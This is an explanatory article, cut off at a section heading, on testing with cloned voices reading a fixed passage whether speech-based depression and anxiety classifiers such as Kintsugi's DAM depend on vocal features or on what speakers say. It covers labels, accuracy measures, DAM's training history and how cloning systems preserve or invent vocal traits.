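# Using voice cloning to test whether a mental-health speech classifier relies on the voice or on the words

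## What these classifiers predict, and why the words are a problem

Speech classifiers for mental health take a short recording of someone talking and return a number meant to track how depressed or anxious that person is. Researchers and companies have proposed using them to screen people by phone or app and to follow symptoms between appointments. Most remain research tools. The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) describes the technique as "not yet ready for use in practice". *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression, and found only two that had validated their results on an independent dataset.

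Makers of these tools often add that the score depends on how a person speaks and not on what the person says. Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026), in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, write that the Depression-Anxiety Model (DAM), which the company Kintsugi released in 2026, works "without reliance on linguistic content or transcription". Other arguments depend on such claims. According to *Validating the efficacy and value proposition of mental fitness vocal biomarkers*, a 2024 cohort study, these tools raise few privacy concerns because they measure qualities of sound and need no speech recognition. Rodrigo and Duñabeitia (2025), in *Listening to the Mind*, expect acoustic measures to carry over from one language to another. Both arguments are much weaker if the score depends on the words. Voice cloning, in which a speech synthesiser copies a particular person's voice, can be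 used to test whether it does.

### From a recording to a score

DAM needs at least 30 seconds of speech from one person. At its sampling rate of 16,000 values per second, a 30-second clip is 480,000 numbers. An encoder, a neural network already trained on a large body of speech, converts these numbers into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing a short stretch of sound. DAM averages the vectors over time into a single list of 768 numbers that represents the whole clip. Smaller networks then turn that list into one score for depression and one for anxiety. DAM splits longer recordings into 30-second segments, scores each segment and averages the results.

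In *Synthetic Speech, Real Signal*, Polle, Parsons and colleagues (2026) use a simpler pipeline. They cut recordings to ten seconds, take 1,024 numbers from an encoder called WavLM, and feed them to a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability.

Training adjusts the network on many recordings, each paired with a questionnaire total, until higher scores tend to go with higher totals. DAM's score ranks speakers but has no unit of its own, so a user who wants a yes-or-no answer must choose a threshold.

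### Where the labels come from

The usual questionnaire for depression is the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested on 6,000 patients. Its nine items correspond to the nine symptoms in the standard psychiatric definition of major depression. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals range from 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20, though Abramenko and colleagues call everything from 15 upwards severe. Many speech studies use the PHQ-8, which leaves out the item about thoughts of death or self-harm. This makes little difference. Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020), in *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, found a correlation of 0.996 between the two totals, and the same cut-off worked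 for both.

The GAD-7 is the equivalent questionnaire for anxiety. It has seven items scored on the same scale, a total range of 0 to 21, and severity bands that start at 5, 10 and 15.

Researchers usually count a total of 10 or more as positive on any of these forms. The sensitivity of that rule is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Kroenke and colleagues compared the PHQ-9 with interviews by mental health professionals and measured 88% for both. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data on 44,503 people and put both at 85% when the comparison was a semi-structured clinical interview. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) reports 89%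 sensitivity and 82% specificity for the GAD-7. The cut-off of 10 is partly a convention. *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9* cites a review that accepted GAD-7 cut-offs from 7 to 10.

These figures are respectable for a form that takes a few minutes, but a positive label falls well short of a diagnosis. Of the 580 patients whom professionals interviewed for the original PHQ-9 study, 103 had totals of 10 or more. Thirty-six of those had major depression, 34 had some other depressive disorder, and 33 had no depressive disorder. For a positive label, Polle and colleagues also require the participant to report a previous diagnosis. DAM's labels are based on the questionnaire totals alone, so even a perfect DAM would only reproduce questionnaire results. Abramenko and colleagues themselves doubt that half a minute of speech on an arbitrary topic can determine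 someone's total.

Depression and anxiety are also hard to distinguish in these data. In Kintsugi's test set, the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 totals correlate at 0.85, while DAM's depression and anxiety scores correlate at 0.999, so DAM effectively produces a single score.

### Measuring accuracy

Studies of these classifiers mostly report two measures, and six invented speakers are enough to show how both work.

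| Speaker | PHQ-9 total | Label at cut-off 10 | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | positive | 8 |
| B | 14 | positive | 5 |
| C | 11 | positive | 3 |
| D | 8 | negative | 6 |
| E | 4 | negative | 2 |
| F | 1 | negative | 1 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive speaker scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Three positives (A, B and C) and three negatives (D, E and F) make nine pairs. A outscores all three negatives, while B and C each outscore E and F but score below D. The positive speaker therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A tied pair counts as half, so a classifier that gave everyone the same score would get 0.5, which is chance.

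Balanced sensitivity, which Abramenko and colleagues write as Sn=Sp, is the value at the threshold where sensitivity and specificity are equal. Put the threshold at 4 and the classifier flags A, B and D. It has caught two of the three positives and cleared two of the three negatives, so the balanced sensitivity is 67%. Chance is 50%. (With six people the rates move in jumps of a third, and lowering the threshold to 2.5 would catch C at no cost. In a sample of thousands, a gain in one rate nearly always costs something in the other.)

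The invented figures are fairly close to real ones. On its test set, DAM reaches an AUC of 0.79 and a balanced sensitivity of 71% for depression. Those numbers are averages over several cut-offs (10 and 15 for the PHQ-9, and 5, 10 and 15 for the GAD-7).

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table and the threshold rose by ten points, both measures would stay the same. Manipulating the audio in a way that raised every speaker's score equally would therefore affect neither measure, although it could ruin a product that ships with a fixed threshold.

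### What a recording contains

The words, or linguistic content, are the part of a recording that a transcript would preserve. Prosody is the pitch, loudness and timing of their delivery, including the pauses. Voice quality is the texture of the sound, such as breathiness or hoarseness. Engineers measure it with quantities like jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in the frequency and strength, respectively, of the vocal folds' vibration.

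Speaker identity covers what stays much the same in a voice from day to day, such as the traces of anatomy, age, sex and accent that let a listener recognise a friend on the phone. It is also correlated with the labels. Women in Spitzer and colleagues' sample averaged 6.1 on the GAD-7 and men 4.6, so a program that detected only the speaker's sex would do a little better than chance at predicting anxiety. Finally, the room and the microphone add echo, background noise and the colouring of a particular device.

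"Vocal biomarker" is a loose term. Rodrigo and Duñabeitia include vocabulary and sentence structure under it, so a product could rely largely on words and still be a "voice biomarker" in their sense. A claim that the words play no part needs the narrower sense of a measurable property of the voice, apart from the words, that varies with a health condition. The usual candidates are prosody and voice quality.

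In 1921, the psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described depressed patients as speaking in a low, slow, hesitant and monotonous voice, as *IHearYou* (Länzlinger, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Modern measurements mostly agree with his description. In the review by Uy and colleagues, depressed people's speech was generally lower or less variable in pitch (examined in 47 studies), quieter (38) and slower (19), with longer or more frequent pauses (27). Results for jitter and shimmer varied more.

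There are exceptions. In *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, researchers recorded patients repeatedly during a course of sleep deprivation therapy. When the patients were less depressed, they spoke faster and paused less, as expected, but their pitch varied less, the reverse of the usual finding. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParaCalib* that some depressive episodes involve agitation, which can make speech tense and fast. They add that a long pause may be a sign of depressive slowing, or the speaker may only be hesitating, planning a sentence or emphasizing a word.

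Prosody depends partly on the words. People describe a funeral and a football match at different tempos, and the words affect delivery even when people read aloud. Uy and colleagues cite a study in which the content of the text introduced variation in pitch. Giving everyone the same text removes the differences in wording and any differences in delivery they caused.

### Why an audio-only model can still use the words

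DAM receives no transcript, and it is tempting to conclude that it cannot use language. But the words are in the sound, and the encoder at the front of DAM comes from Whisper, a speech recognition system. Whisper's encoder passes its vectors to a second network that writes out the text. That second network has no other access to the audio, so the vectors must contain whatever it needs to work out the words. Kintsugi's developers took this encoder and trained it further to predict questionnaire totals. Such training strengthens any feature of the vectors that helps the prediction, whether the feature reflects a flat pitch or a gloomy turn of phrase. Averaging over time blurs the order of the words but can leave a good deal of the vocabulary and topic. (DAM's developers also trained part of it to imitate a text model, which gives the words a second way in.)

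A classifier will then use the words if they help it predict, and they do. Uy and colleagues note that depressed speakers tend to use more self-focused and less positive language. Kintsugi's participants talked about harmless subjects such as a favourite holiday, sport or actor, but a classifier that Abramenko and colleagues trained on the transcripts alone still reached an AUC of 0.747 for depression, slightly above the 0.740 of their first audio-only model.

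Polle and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they gave their classifiers only audio features. Some of their recordings were answers to a question about the speaker's mood. When clones repeated each speaker's own answer, AUC typically fell by 1.5 points (0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale) compared with real speech. When all the clones read one set passage instead, it fell by 10.4 points. For recordings in which everyone had read the same paragraph, the drop was about 2 points with either kind of clone. This suggests that the audio features of the mood answers carried a good deal of what people said. The study's encoder, WavLM, was trained on unlabelled speech rather than transcripts, so the problem is not limited to encoders built for speech recognition.

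### Shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers say a model uses a shortcut when its accuracy comes from a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but isn't the cue its makers claim or intend it to use. Suppose a learner driver passes a multiple-choice theory test by noticing that the longest answer is usually right. This is a shortcut only if her pass is taken to show that she knows the rules of the road, rather than just that she can pass this test. A new test with answers of equal length would expose the shortcut.

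Whether words count as a shortcut also depends on what the makers claim about the score. Words are real evidence about depression, and a good clinician pays attention to them. A company could reasonably use them in a score it advertised as based on speech as a whole, including wording. They become a problem when the makers say that the score ignores what people talk about. A user who relies on that statement might give the same score equal weight after a chat about football and after a call to a debt adviser, even though the subject of the call could have moved the score by itself.

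### The logic of the fixed-passage test

A fixed-passage test removes differences in wording by having a clone of each speaker's voice read the same text. A cloning system copies each voice from a real clip, and the tester compares the classifier's scores for the clones with the original speakers' questionnaire labels. A classifier that used only the words would give every clone the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5. An AUC reliably above that must come from something that still differs between the clones. This could be prosody or voice quality that survived the copying, but it could also be the speaker's identity or traces of the original room and microphone. DAM's AUC in such a test was 0.67 to 0.69, compared with 0.79 on the original recordings. The drop is harder to interpret than the remaining above-chance performance, because cloning can damage the voice as well as replace the words.

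## Before cloning: finding how words could reach the score

Cloning hundreds of voices takes work, and the result is easier to interpret if the tester already knows whether the words could affect the score. A tester can learn much of this without synthetic speech by finding out exactly what the makers claim, tracing how they trained the model, and measuring how well the words alone predict the labels.

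### Writing down the claim

Kintsugi was a company in Berkeley, California, that developed software to flag possible depression and anxiety. Its slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describe a program that runs in the background of a telehealth call and needs 20 seconds of speech. *Mental health funding bonanza* (Aguilar, 12 February 2026) reported that the company, which had raised about $26 million, was closing and releasing its core technology. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), a post by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, says Kintsugi closed because it ran out of money after four years of dealing with the FDA. The model is now on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

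The claim to test is on the model card, the page that documents a released model. According to the card, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, DAM operates "exclusively on the acoustic properties of the speech signal" and extracts voice biomarkers "rather than semantic or lexical information". Kintsugi made different claims elsewhere. In the company's closing letter, its founder Grace Chang writes of listening to how people speak and not just what they say, so the words may be used too. In the slides, the company calls its product "language-agnostic", yet the card restricts DAM to English, and DAM is built on the English-only version of Whisper. Abramenko and colleagues, who were Kintsugi's machine-learning team, report in their abstract that "lexical features extracted from audio" improved predictions in production.

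These claims need different evidence. Above-chance accuracy on clones that all read one passage would support Chang's version, in which the voice contributes something. The card's stricter version is that the score should not change when only the words change and the voice and delivery stay the same. If so, accuracy should not fall when everyone reads the same text, except from damage done by the cloning. A tester who hasn't written down which claim they are testing can easily take evidence for the weaker one as evidence for the stricter one.

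### Tracing the training

Abramenko and colleagues had 64,828 recordings, 863 hours in all, which participants made on their own phones, tablets and laptops. (They put the number of participants at 34,457, but their training, validation and test groups add up to 35,143. These groups are meant to share no speakers, so either a figure is wrong or several hundred people are in more than one group.)

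An early clue comes from the team's comparison of four encoders. Two came from Whisper and were trained to transcribe speech. The other two were trained for speaker verification, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, which rewards ignoring the words. After further training on depression labels, the Whisper encoders reached AUCs of 0.687 and 0.668, and the speaker-verification encoders 0.640 and 0.630. These figures come from an earlier dataset, so they aren't comparable with the later ones. Abramenko and colleagues credit the larger Whisper encoder's size and the amount of speech used to train both Whisper encoders, 680,000 hours against 4,000. They may be right, but better access to the words would also produce this ranking. The comparison can't separate the two explanations because the encoders differ in both scale and training task.

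After choosing Whisper, the team built six models in turn. Model 1, the plain version, is a Whisper encoder with small trainable additions to its frozen weights. It learns to rank speakers by questionnaire total. Model 3 adds a penalty whenever two clips from the same person get different scores. The penalty discourages the model from basing a score on a stray phrase in one clip. It probably does less to stop the model from using the subject matter, because the two clips are usually neighbouring half-minutes and often on the same topic.

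Model 2 is the first to use text, and it takes only transcripts. It uses BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each transcript into 768 numbers, and predicts the questionnaire totals from those. Model 4, the "teacher", takes both the audio and the transcript and adds the scores of Models 2 and 3. Model 5, the "student", takes only the audio and learns to reproduce the teacher's score for each clip. Part of that score comes from the transcript, and the student can match that part only by using features of the audio that correlate with it.

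Abramenko and colleagues are open about the purpose. For reasons of privacy and consent, Kintsugi could only release a model that did no transcription, so they set out to pass on whatever their text models had learned to a model that hears only the audio. Model 6, which became DAM, does this more directly than the student. The team built it in four steps:

1. Train a Whisper encoder on the questionnaire totals, with the consistency penalty, as in Model 3.
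2. Train BERT on the transcripts to predict the same totals, as in Model 2.
3. Train a second Whisper encoder to produce, from the sound of each clip, the 768 numbers that BERT produces from its transcript.
4. Freeze both encoders and train the final layers to turn their combined output into a depression score and an anxiety score.

Step 3 is hard to reconcile with the model card. BERT's 768 numbers depend only on the transcript, so if a cheerful speaker and a miserable one say the same sentence, the second encoder has the same target for both. It can match that target best if its output doesn't vary with the voice and captures what the sentence conveys, or at least the part that helped BERT predict questionnaire totals.

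The second encoder could also get close to its target without recognising any words. If flat voices and gloomy sentences tend to occur together in the training data, the encoder could predict BERT's numbers for a gloomy sentence fairly well from a flat voice alone. Abramenko and colleagues don't report how closely the encoder's output matches BERT's, so it is unclear how much of the match comes from this. Anyone with the released model could find out by recording ten people reading the same ten sentences. Whether the output varies mostly with the sentence or with the reader would show whether the encoder is tracking words or voices.

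The card explicitly excludes lexical information, so its claim can't be defended by arguing that words reach the model as sound and that everything DAM uses is therefore acoustic. In that sense, the claim would be true of any speech recogniser. The card also describes the architecture as Whisper plus further training and doesn't mention BERT or transcripts, so someone who read only the card would not learn that text had played any part. The paper, which explains all this, came out three months after the model.

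### Training a text-only baseline

The training history shows that words could affect DAM's score, but they would have helped the model only if they predicted the labels in the data. To test this, a tester transcribes the recordings, trains a baseline classifier on the transcripts, and scores it on the same speakers and labels as the audio model. Kintsugi's Model 2 is a baseline of this kind.

| Model | Input when scoring | Role of transcripts in training | AUC, depression | AUC, anxiety |
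|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | audio | none after Whisper's own training | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| 2 | transcript | the only input | 0.747 | 0.736 |
| 3 | audio | none after Whisper's own training | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| 4 (teacher) | audio and transcript | half of the combined score | 0.789 | 0.783 |
| 5 (student) | audio | shaped the scores it learned to copy | 0.779 | 0.773 |
| 6 (DAM) | audio | supplied the targets for one encoder | 0.788 | 0.781 |

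For depression, the text-only model and the first audio model are only 0.007 apart. With about 5,350 people in the test set, each figure has a sampling error of a little under 0.01, so this is a tie. Ties like it turn up elsewhere. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) compared text and speech models on several depression datasets and found average scores of 76.7% and 76.6%. (The measure was a weighted F1, which combines the share of flagged people who are positive with the share of positives flagged.)

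Kintsugi's tie is the more surprising one because its prompts were so innocuous, but answers to neutral questions can still be informative. Mood may affect how people describe a favourite holiday. The choice of topic may also matter, since participants picked their own prompt. If older people prefer certain prompts and also have lower totals, the topic predicts the label without revealing anything about mood. Abramenko and colleagues do not break the result down by prompt.

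The later rows roughly show how much DAM gained from text. Model 3 reached 0.771 without transcripts and 0.789 with them, while DAM reached 0.788 without them. Imitating BERT therefore seems to have recovered nearly all of what the transcripts had added. However, DAM has two encoders and Model 3 has one, and there was no control to test whether a second encoder trained without any text might also have helped. The gain of 0.017 also excludes the contribution of any words Model 3 could already pick up through Whisper.

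The teacher's score allows another rough check, on how much the audio and text scores overlap. Suppose the scores of Models 2 and 3 follow bell curves within each group and make unrelated errors. Converting an AUC to a z-value (the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area below it) gives 0.665 for Model 2 and 0.742 for Model 3. The combined z-value would be √(0.665² + 0.742²), or 0.996, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.84. The actual figure was 0.789, so the two models' scores overlap a great deal. One would expect this if the audio model was already using the words, but also if severely depressed people both sound worse and say gloomier things, so the overlap alone can't show that the audio model used the words.

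The baseline has a similar limit. It measures how well a model can do with the words alone, but an audio model might reach the same AUC from the voice alone. A high baseline is therefore a reason to run the cloning test rather than skip it.

A low baseline may only mean that the text model was weak. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) transcribed 1,108 recorded visits to primary-care doctors and tried to predict whether each patient's PHQ-9 total was 10 or more. Using only the patients' words, a classifier based on counts of word categories reached an AUC of 0.557. One based on sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, reached 0.720, and a large language model with no special training reached 0.736. Someone who had tried only the first might have concluded that the patients' words hardly mattered. The automatic transcripts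 had an error rate of about 45% (probably an overestimate) on the subset that also had manual transcripts, so this check can be useful even when transcription is poor.

### How weak cues add up

Kintsugi has not released its audio, for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot examine which words go with which labels in that data, but they can do so in DAIC-WOZ, a public set of 189 interviews that researchers have used as a standard benchmark for nearly a decade. A human operator in another room controls the interviewer, an animated character named Ellie. The labels come from the PHQ-8.

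In *DepFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek R1 to label 9,234 participant utterances from the training set as positive, neutral or negative. Among depressed speakers, 36.2% of utterances were negative and 30.0% were positive, compared with 30.2% and 35.2% among the other speakers. A chi-square test of independence between sentiment and diagnosis gave χ² = 38.03 (p < 10⁻⁸), and Li and colleagues conclude that the two are "strongly coupled".

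The tiny p-value mostly reflects the number of utterances. Cramér's V measures the strength of such an association on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For a table with two groups it is the square root of chi-square divided by the number of observations:

V = √(38.03 / 9,234) ≈ 0.064

By the usual rule of thumb, even 0.1 counts as small. Ranking speakers by the sentiment of one random utterance each would give an AUC of about 0.54. The p-value is also too low, because the test treats the utterances as independent when they come from only 107 people, about 86 each. Under the standard correction for clustered data, a correlation of just over 0.06 between utterances from the same person would make the result non-significant at the 5% level.

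"Strongly coupled" isn't a fair description of single utterances. But a classifier may have a whole interview to work with. Suppose it scores each negative utterance +1, each neutral one 0 and each positive one −1, and adds up the scores. The next table shows the AUC this rule would reach at the rates in DAIC-WOZ, first with independent utterances and then with a correlation of 0.05 between utterances from the same person. The 0.05 is only an illustration, but some correlation is certain, because some people talk more gloomily than others whether or not they are depressed.

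| Utterances per speaker | AUC if independent | AUC with correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 86 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

A nearly worthless cue becomes a good classifier under independence, but only a mediocre one with a modest correlation. More talk hardly helps in the correlated case, because the rule can never do better than about 0.67. Real data looks more like this case. In the doctors' visits that Chen and colleagues studied, the language model reached 0.675 from the first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of the patient's speech, less than a minute of talk. The full transcripts, about eight times as long on average, raised this only to 0.736.

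Sentiment in DAIC-WOZ is therefore a usable cue over a whole interview but a poor one over a single sentence. It is also a crude summary of the words, and a model that can use topics and phrasing has more information. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) combined separate predictions from the sound, the transcript and the timing of the conversation on this dataset. Tuning the weights on the development set gave the sound a weight of zero. With so few interviews to tune on, the exact figure may not mean much, but the result is not encouraging for anyone who uses DAIC-WOZ to show that the voice is what matters.

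### The interviewer's words

An interview also contains the interviewer's words. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained classifiers only on what the interviewer, Ellie, said. The best reached an F1 of 0.88 (averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups), compared with 0.85 for the same type of model trained on the participants' answers. Flagging only the people both models flagged gave an F1 of 0.90, at the time the highest text-only result on the dataset.

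Ellie's operator chose from 191 fixed prompts based on the participant's answers. Ellie might ask anyone about a past diagnosis of depression, but a yes led to follow-ups about how long ago it was, whether the person still went to therapy, and why they had stopped. A classifier that detects these follow-ups can infer the participant's answer from Ellie's prompts. Most of the revealing prompts came after the halfway point. A second type of model had an F1 of 0.84 on both the full set of Ellie's prompts and the later half alone, but only 0.60 on the first half.

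*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in other interviews. On ANDROIDS, a set of Italian recordings, one type of model reached 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. The paper's held-out results for DAIC-WOZ are much weaker. The model that had scored 0.88 on Ellie's prompts got 0.62 on the 47 test interviews, barely ahead of the 0.59 it got from participants' answers. The other type of model did clearly better with the participants' words (0.68) than with Ellie's (0.53). The 0.88 came from the same 35 development interviews that the researchers had used to pick their best settings. Ellie's prompts carry information about the label, but probably less than the first figures suggested.

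All of these classifiers used text. An audio encoder that picks up words will also pick up the interviewer's words if the interviewer is audible in the recording. This can't happen with Kintsugi's data, where each recording has a single talker. With interview data, the tester should cut the interviewer's turns before measuring accuracy on the original recordings. Otherwise the starting AUC will partly reflect a cue that no clone of the participant could reproduce, and the drop after cloning will look larger than it should. Cutting the turns still leaves some of the cue, because people repeat the question in their answers. Asked whether therapy was useful, one participant in E-DAIC, an extension of DAIC-WOZ, answered "therapy is useful", which reveals the question.

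## Cloning the speakers into a set passage

After removing any other voices from the recordings, the tester can have a clone of each speaker read the same text. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) traces the term "voice cloning" to researchers who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. Those clones had to be intelligible and sound like the right person. Clones used in a fixed-passage test must also preserve any vocal features associated with depression or anxiety, which developers of cloning systems rarely check.

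### From a reference recording to new speech

A cloning system takes a text and a reference recording, the real clip from which it copies the voice. Most recent systems can copy a new voice without retraining. The text doesn't fully determine how the words should be spoken. In King's example, "I like apples", a speaker might stress any of the three words. Averaging the possibilities would produce speech unlike anything a person would say, so current systems pick one at random from the likely ones. Running the same voice and text twice therefore gives two different clones.

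Systems differ in how they represent the speaker. CSM, the Conversational Speech Model from the company Sesame, continues from the reference as if the same person had kept talking. (Abramenko and colleagues made their clones with "Sesame TTS", presumably this model.) The operator supplies the reference, its transcript and the new text. Iribe and Kumar (2025), in *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*, describe what happens next:

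1. Mimi, a codec (a program that compresses sound into codes and back), divides the reference into frames of 80 milliseconds. It describes each frame with several tokens, which are entries from learned codebooks. The first token mainly records which speech sound is present, and the others add finer detail, including what makes the voice recognisable.
2. A large network called the backbone reads the text and the reference tokens, and predicts the first token of the next frame.
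3. A smaller network, the audio decoder, fills in the rest of that frame's tokens.
4. The new frame joins the context, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model produces an end marker. Mimi turns the new tokens into sound.

The context holds about two minutes of audio, including both the reference recording and the new speech. At 12.5 frames per second, a 56-second recording (the average length in Kintsugi's data) takes up 700 of the 2,048 positions, and a 40-second passage takes up another 500.

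Jitter and shimmer, two measures of voice quality, describe variation from one vibration of the voice to the next, but an 80-millisecond frame covers between 8 and 16 vibrations of a typical speaking voice. The tokens can record that a stretch of speech sounds rough, but Mimi has to recreate the individual irregularities, which may not match the speaker's own.

ZONOS2, from the company Zyphra, uses a separate network to reduce the reference clip to a speaker embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers that summarises how the voice sounds (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026, *ZONOS2 Technical Report*). The network's design, ECAPA-TDNN, is one of the two speaker-verification encoders that Kintsugi tried for detecting depression. The speech generator receives a version of this list before the text. It never receives the clip itself and needs no transcript of it.

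The full embedding turned out to contain too much. It included the length of the clip, the background noise, the words and the position of the pauses. During training the embedding came from the same utterance that the model was learning to produce, so the model could cheat by reading these details from the embedding. When it then had to speak a new text, it sometimes produced silence or babble. Clark and colleagues dealt with this mainly by using linear discriminant analysis to cut the 2,048 numbers to 1,024. The method looks for directions in the embedding with a high value of

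(variance between speakers) / (variance between recordings of the same speaker)

Suppose one direction tracks how deep a voice is, with a variance of 9 between speakers and 1 within them. Another tracks background noise, with variances of 2 and 4. The ratios are 9 and 0.5, so the method keeps depth and suppresses noise.

This is sensible for most uses of cloning, but it could be a problem for a depression test, because depression comes and goes while the anatomy of the throat stays much the same. If the data included recordings of the same person in both good and bad months, the method would tend to suppress the effects of mood on the voice. If all of a person's recordings came from one afternoon, the effects of their mood that day would look like part of their identity and could be kept. Clark and colleagues don't report how far apart the recordings were.

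Some systems combine the two approaches. *CosyVoice* (2024) describes one that continues from the reference's tokens and also uses a speaker embedding.

### What the clone keeps and what the system invents

| Property | Continuing from the reference (CSM) | Speaker embedding (ZONOS2) |
|---|---|---|
| Timbre, the characteristic sound of the voice | mostly copied | mostly copied |
| Accent | partly copied | partly copied |
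| Room and microphone | often copied | mostly suppressed |
| Flat or lively intonation | often copied | less certain |
| Average pace | may follow the reference | a setting, or the system's guess |
| Position of pauses, hesitations and emphasis | mostly invented | mostly invented |

The table is a rough guide, and individual systems vary. According to King, embeddings from speaker verification mainly capture the physical characteristics of the vocal tract and tend to miss accent and personal intonation. Continuing from a clip can preserve more, but the operator can't control what is preserved. King gives the example of Microsoft's VALL-E, which copies the speaker's emotion and acoustic surroundings from a three-second clip but could not reproduce a Scottish accent. *Towards Real-world Environment-aware Zero-shot Text-to-speech Synthesis via Disentangled Audio Infilling* (2026) likewise concludes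 that current systems either discard the acoustic environment or mix it up with the speaker. If they mix it up, the classifier may be responding to room acoustics copied from the original recording.

There is good evidence that intonation can carry over into a clone. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, cloned the same speakers reading the same texts, using either lively or flat reference recordings. Listeners preferred the clones from lively references in 75.7% of comparisons and those from flat references in 19.2%. This is encouraging because a monotonous voice is one of the classic signs of depression, and the test needs clones that preserve it.

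Hu and colleagues then retrained the system to take its delivery from the text instead. When both versions used the same flat references, listeners preferred the retrained one by 67.4% to 25.7%. An automatic measure of similarity to the speaker fell from 0.72 to 0.59 in English. A tester should avoid systems trained this way, because they could give a depressed speaker's clone a liveliness the speaker lacked.

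Timing is harder to copy. A speaker's pauses belong to the sentences they were saying, and the new text has different sentences. The system has to decide where this voice would stop for breath or hesitate, and mostly goes by what speakers in its training data did. Average pace is an exception in some systems. *ZipVoice* (2025) sets the length of the clone with a simple rule:

length of clone = length of reference × (tokens in new text / tokens in reference text)

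If two people each say 50 tokens in their reference recordings, one in 10 seconds and the other in 14, their clones will take 40 and 56 seconds to read a 200-token passage. The rule gives the slower speaker's clone the same 56 seconds whether that speaker drew out every word or spoke normally and then stopped for four seconds.

ZONOS2 has a speaking-rate setting, so the tester can generate one set of clones that all speak at the same rate and another in which each clone speaks at its original speaker's rate. If the classifier does better on the second set, it is probably using speaking rate.

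Slow speech and pauses were among the most common signs of depression in Uy and colleagues' review. *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* also links more severe depression to less speaking time and, in most studies, to more pausing. A classifier that relied entirely on pauses would ignore the words, as its makers claim, but it could still fail a fixed-passage test because the clones' pauses come from the cloning system rather than the speakers. A tester who saw only the drop in AUC would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the words.

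A classifier that relied on vocal roughness would have a better chance with cloned speech. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* found that jitter and shimmer were among the clearest signs of depression in two separate groups of patients. Both are part of a voice's texture, so a cloning system can at least approximate them in any sentence.

The speaker's original words can also affect the clone's delivery. If someone slows down to describe a funeral in the reference, the clone may read the set passage slowly too. So the clones can still differ because of the original words, even though they all read the same passage. In CSM, the transcript of the reference may also affect delivery directly, because the model takes it as input and its developers designed it to fit its tone to the conversation so far. A gloomy transcript might make it read gloomily even if the speaker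 sounded cheerful. Nobody seems to have tested this, but CosyVoice guards against a related problem. When the new text is in another language, it drops the reference's transcript and tokens so that the original language doesn't affect the intonation.

### Choosing the system and the reference

An open system can run on the tester's own computers, so the recordings can stay there. The tester can also keep the same version throughout, and other researchers can repeat the work. Proprietary systems sometimes produce closer copies, but the difference can be too small to justify sending patients' voices to another company. On Clark and colleagues' test of clean English read speech, the best proprietary system scored 79.9 out of 100 for similarity to the speaker, and the open system ZONOS2 scored 78.6.

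These scores are also a poor guide to whether a system preserves signs of depression. Polle and colleagues compared eight open systems on that question, so their results are a better starting point. It would be sensible to use one system that continues from the reference and one that relies on an embedding. They have different weaknesses, so a result that holds for both is less likely to be an artifact of the cloning.

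A few seconds of speech are enough to copy a speaker's timbre but may contain only one pause. Polle and colleagues trimmed the silence from both ends of each recording and kept up to ten seconds, a length they chose to capture the speaker with a reasonable amount of computation and to suit all eight systems. A tester of DAM who clones from ten seconds gives the cloning system less evidence about the speaker than DAM normally has. For a system like CSM, a 30-second reference seems better. King notes that a tester who has the speaker's permission can usually get a recording long enough to retrain the system on that voice. Retraining might capture more of the speaker's habits, but it would be laborious for hundreds of people.

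Noise in the reference can end up in the clone. Choosing a quieter stretch of the recording is safer than using noise-reduction software, which may remove some of the speaker's breathiness, itself a kind of noise, along with the hiss. ZONOS2 has an optional Quality Mode that makes speech clearer but less like the speaker's. On a set of difficult English texts, it cut the share of misspoken words from 15.0% to 2.7% and lowered similarity from 62.1 to 58.2. It may be unnecessary for an easy passage.

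What people say in the reference also matters, as the funeral example shows. If everyone in the study read the same paragraph, as in Polle and colleagues' study, that reading makes the best reference. In Kintsugi's data everyone spoke freely, so the tester can only choose stretches on neutral topics or check whether the result changes with the topic.

### Choosing the passage

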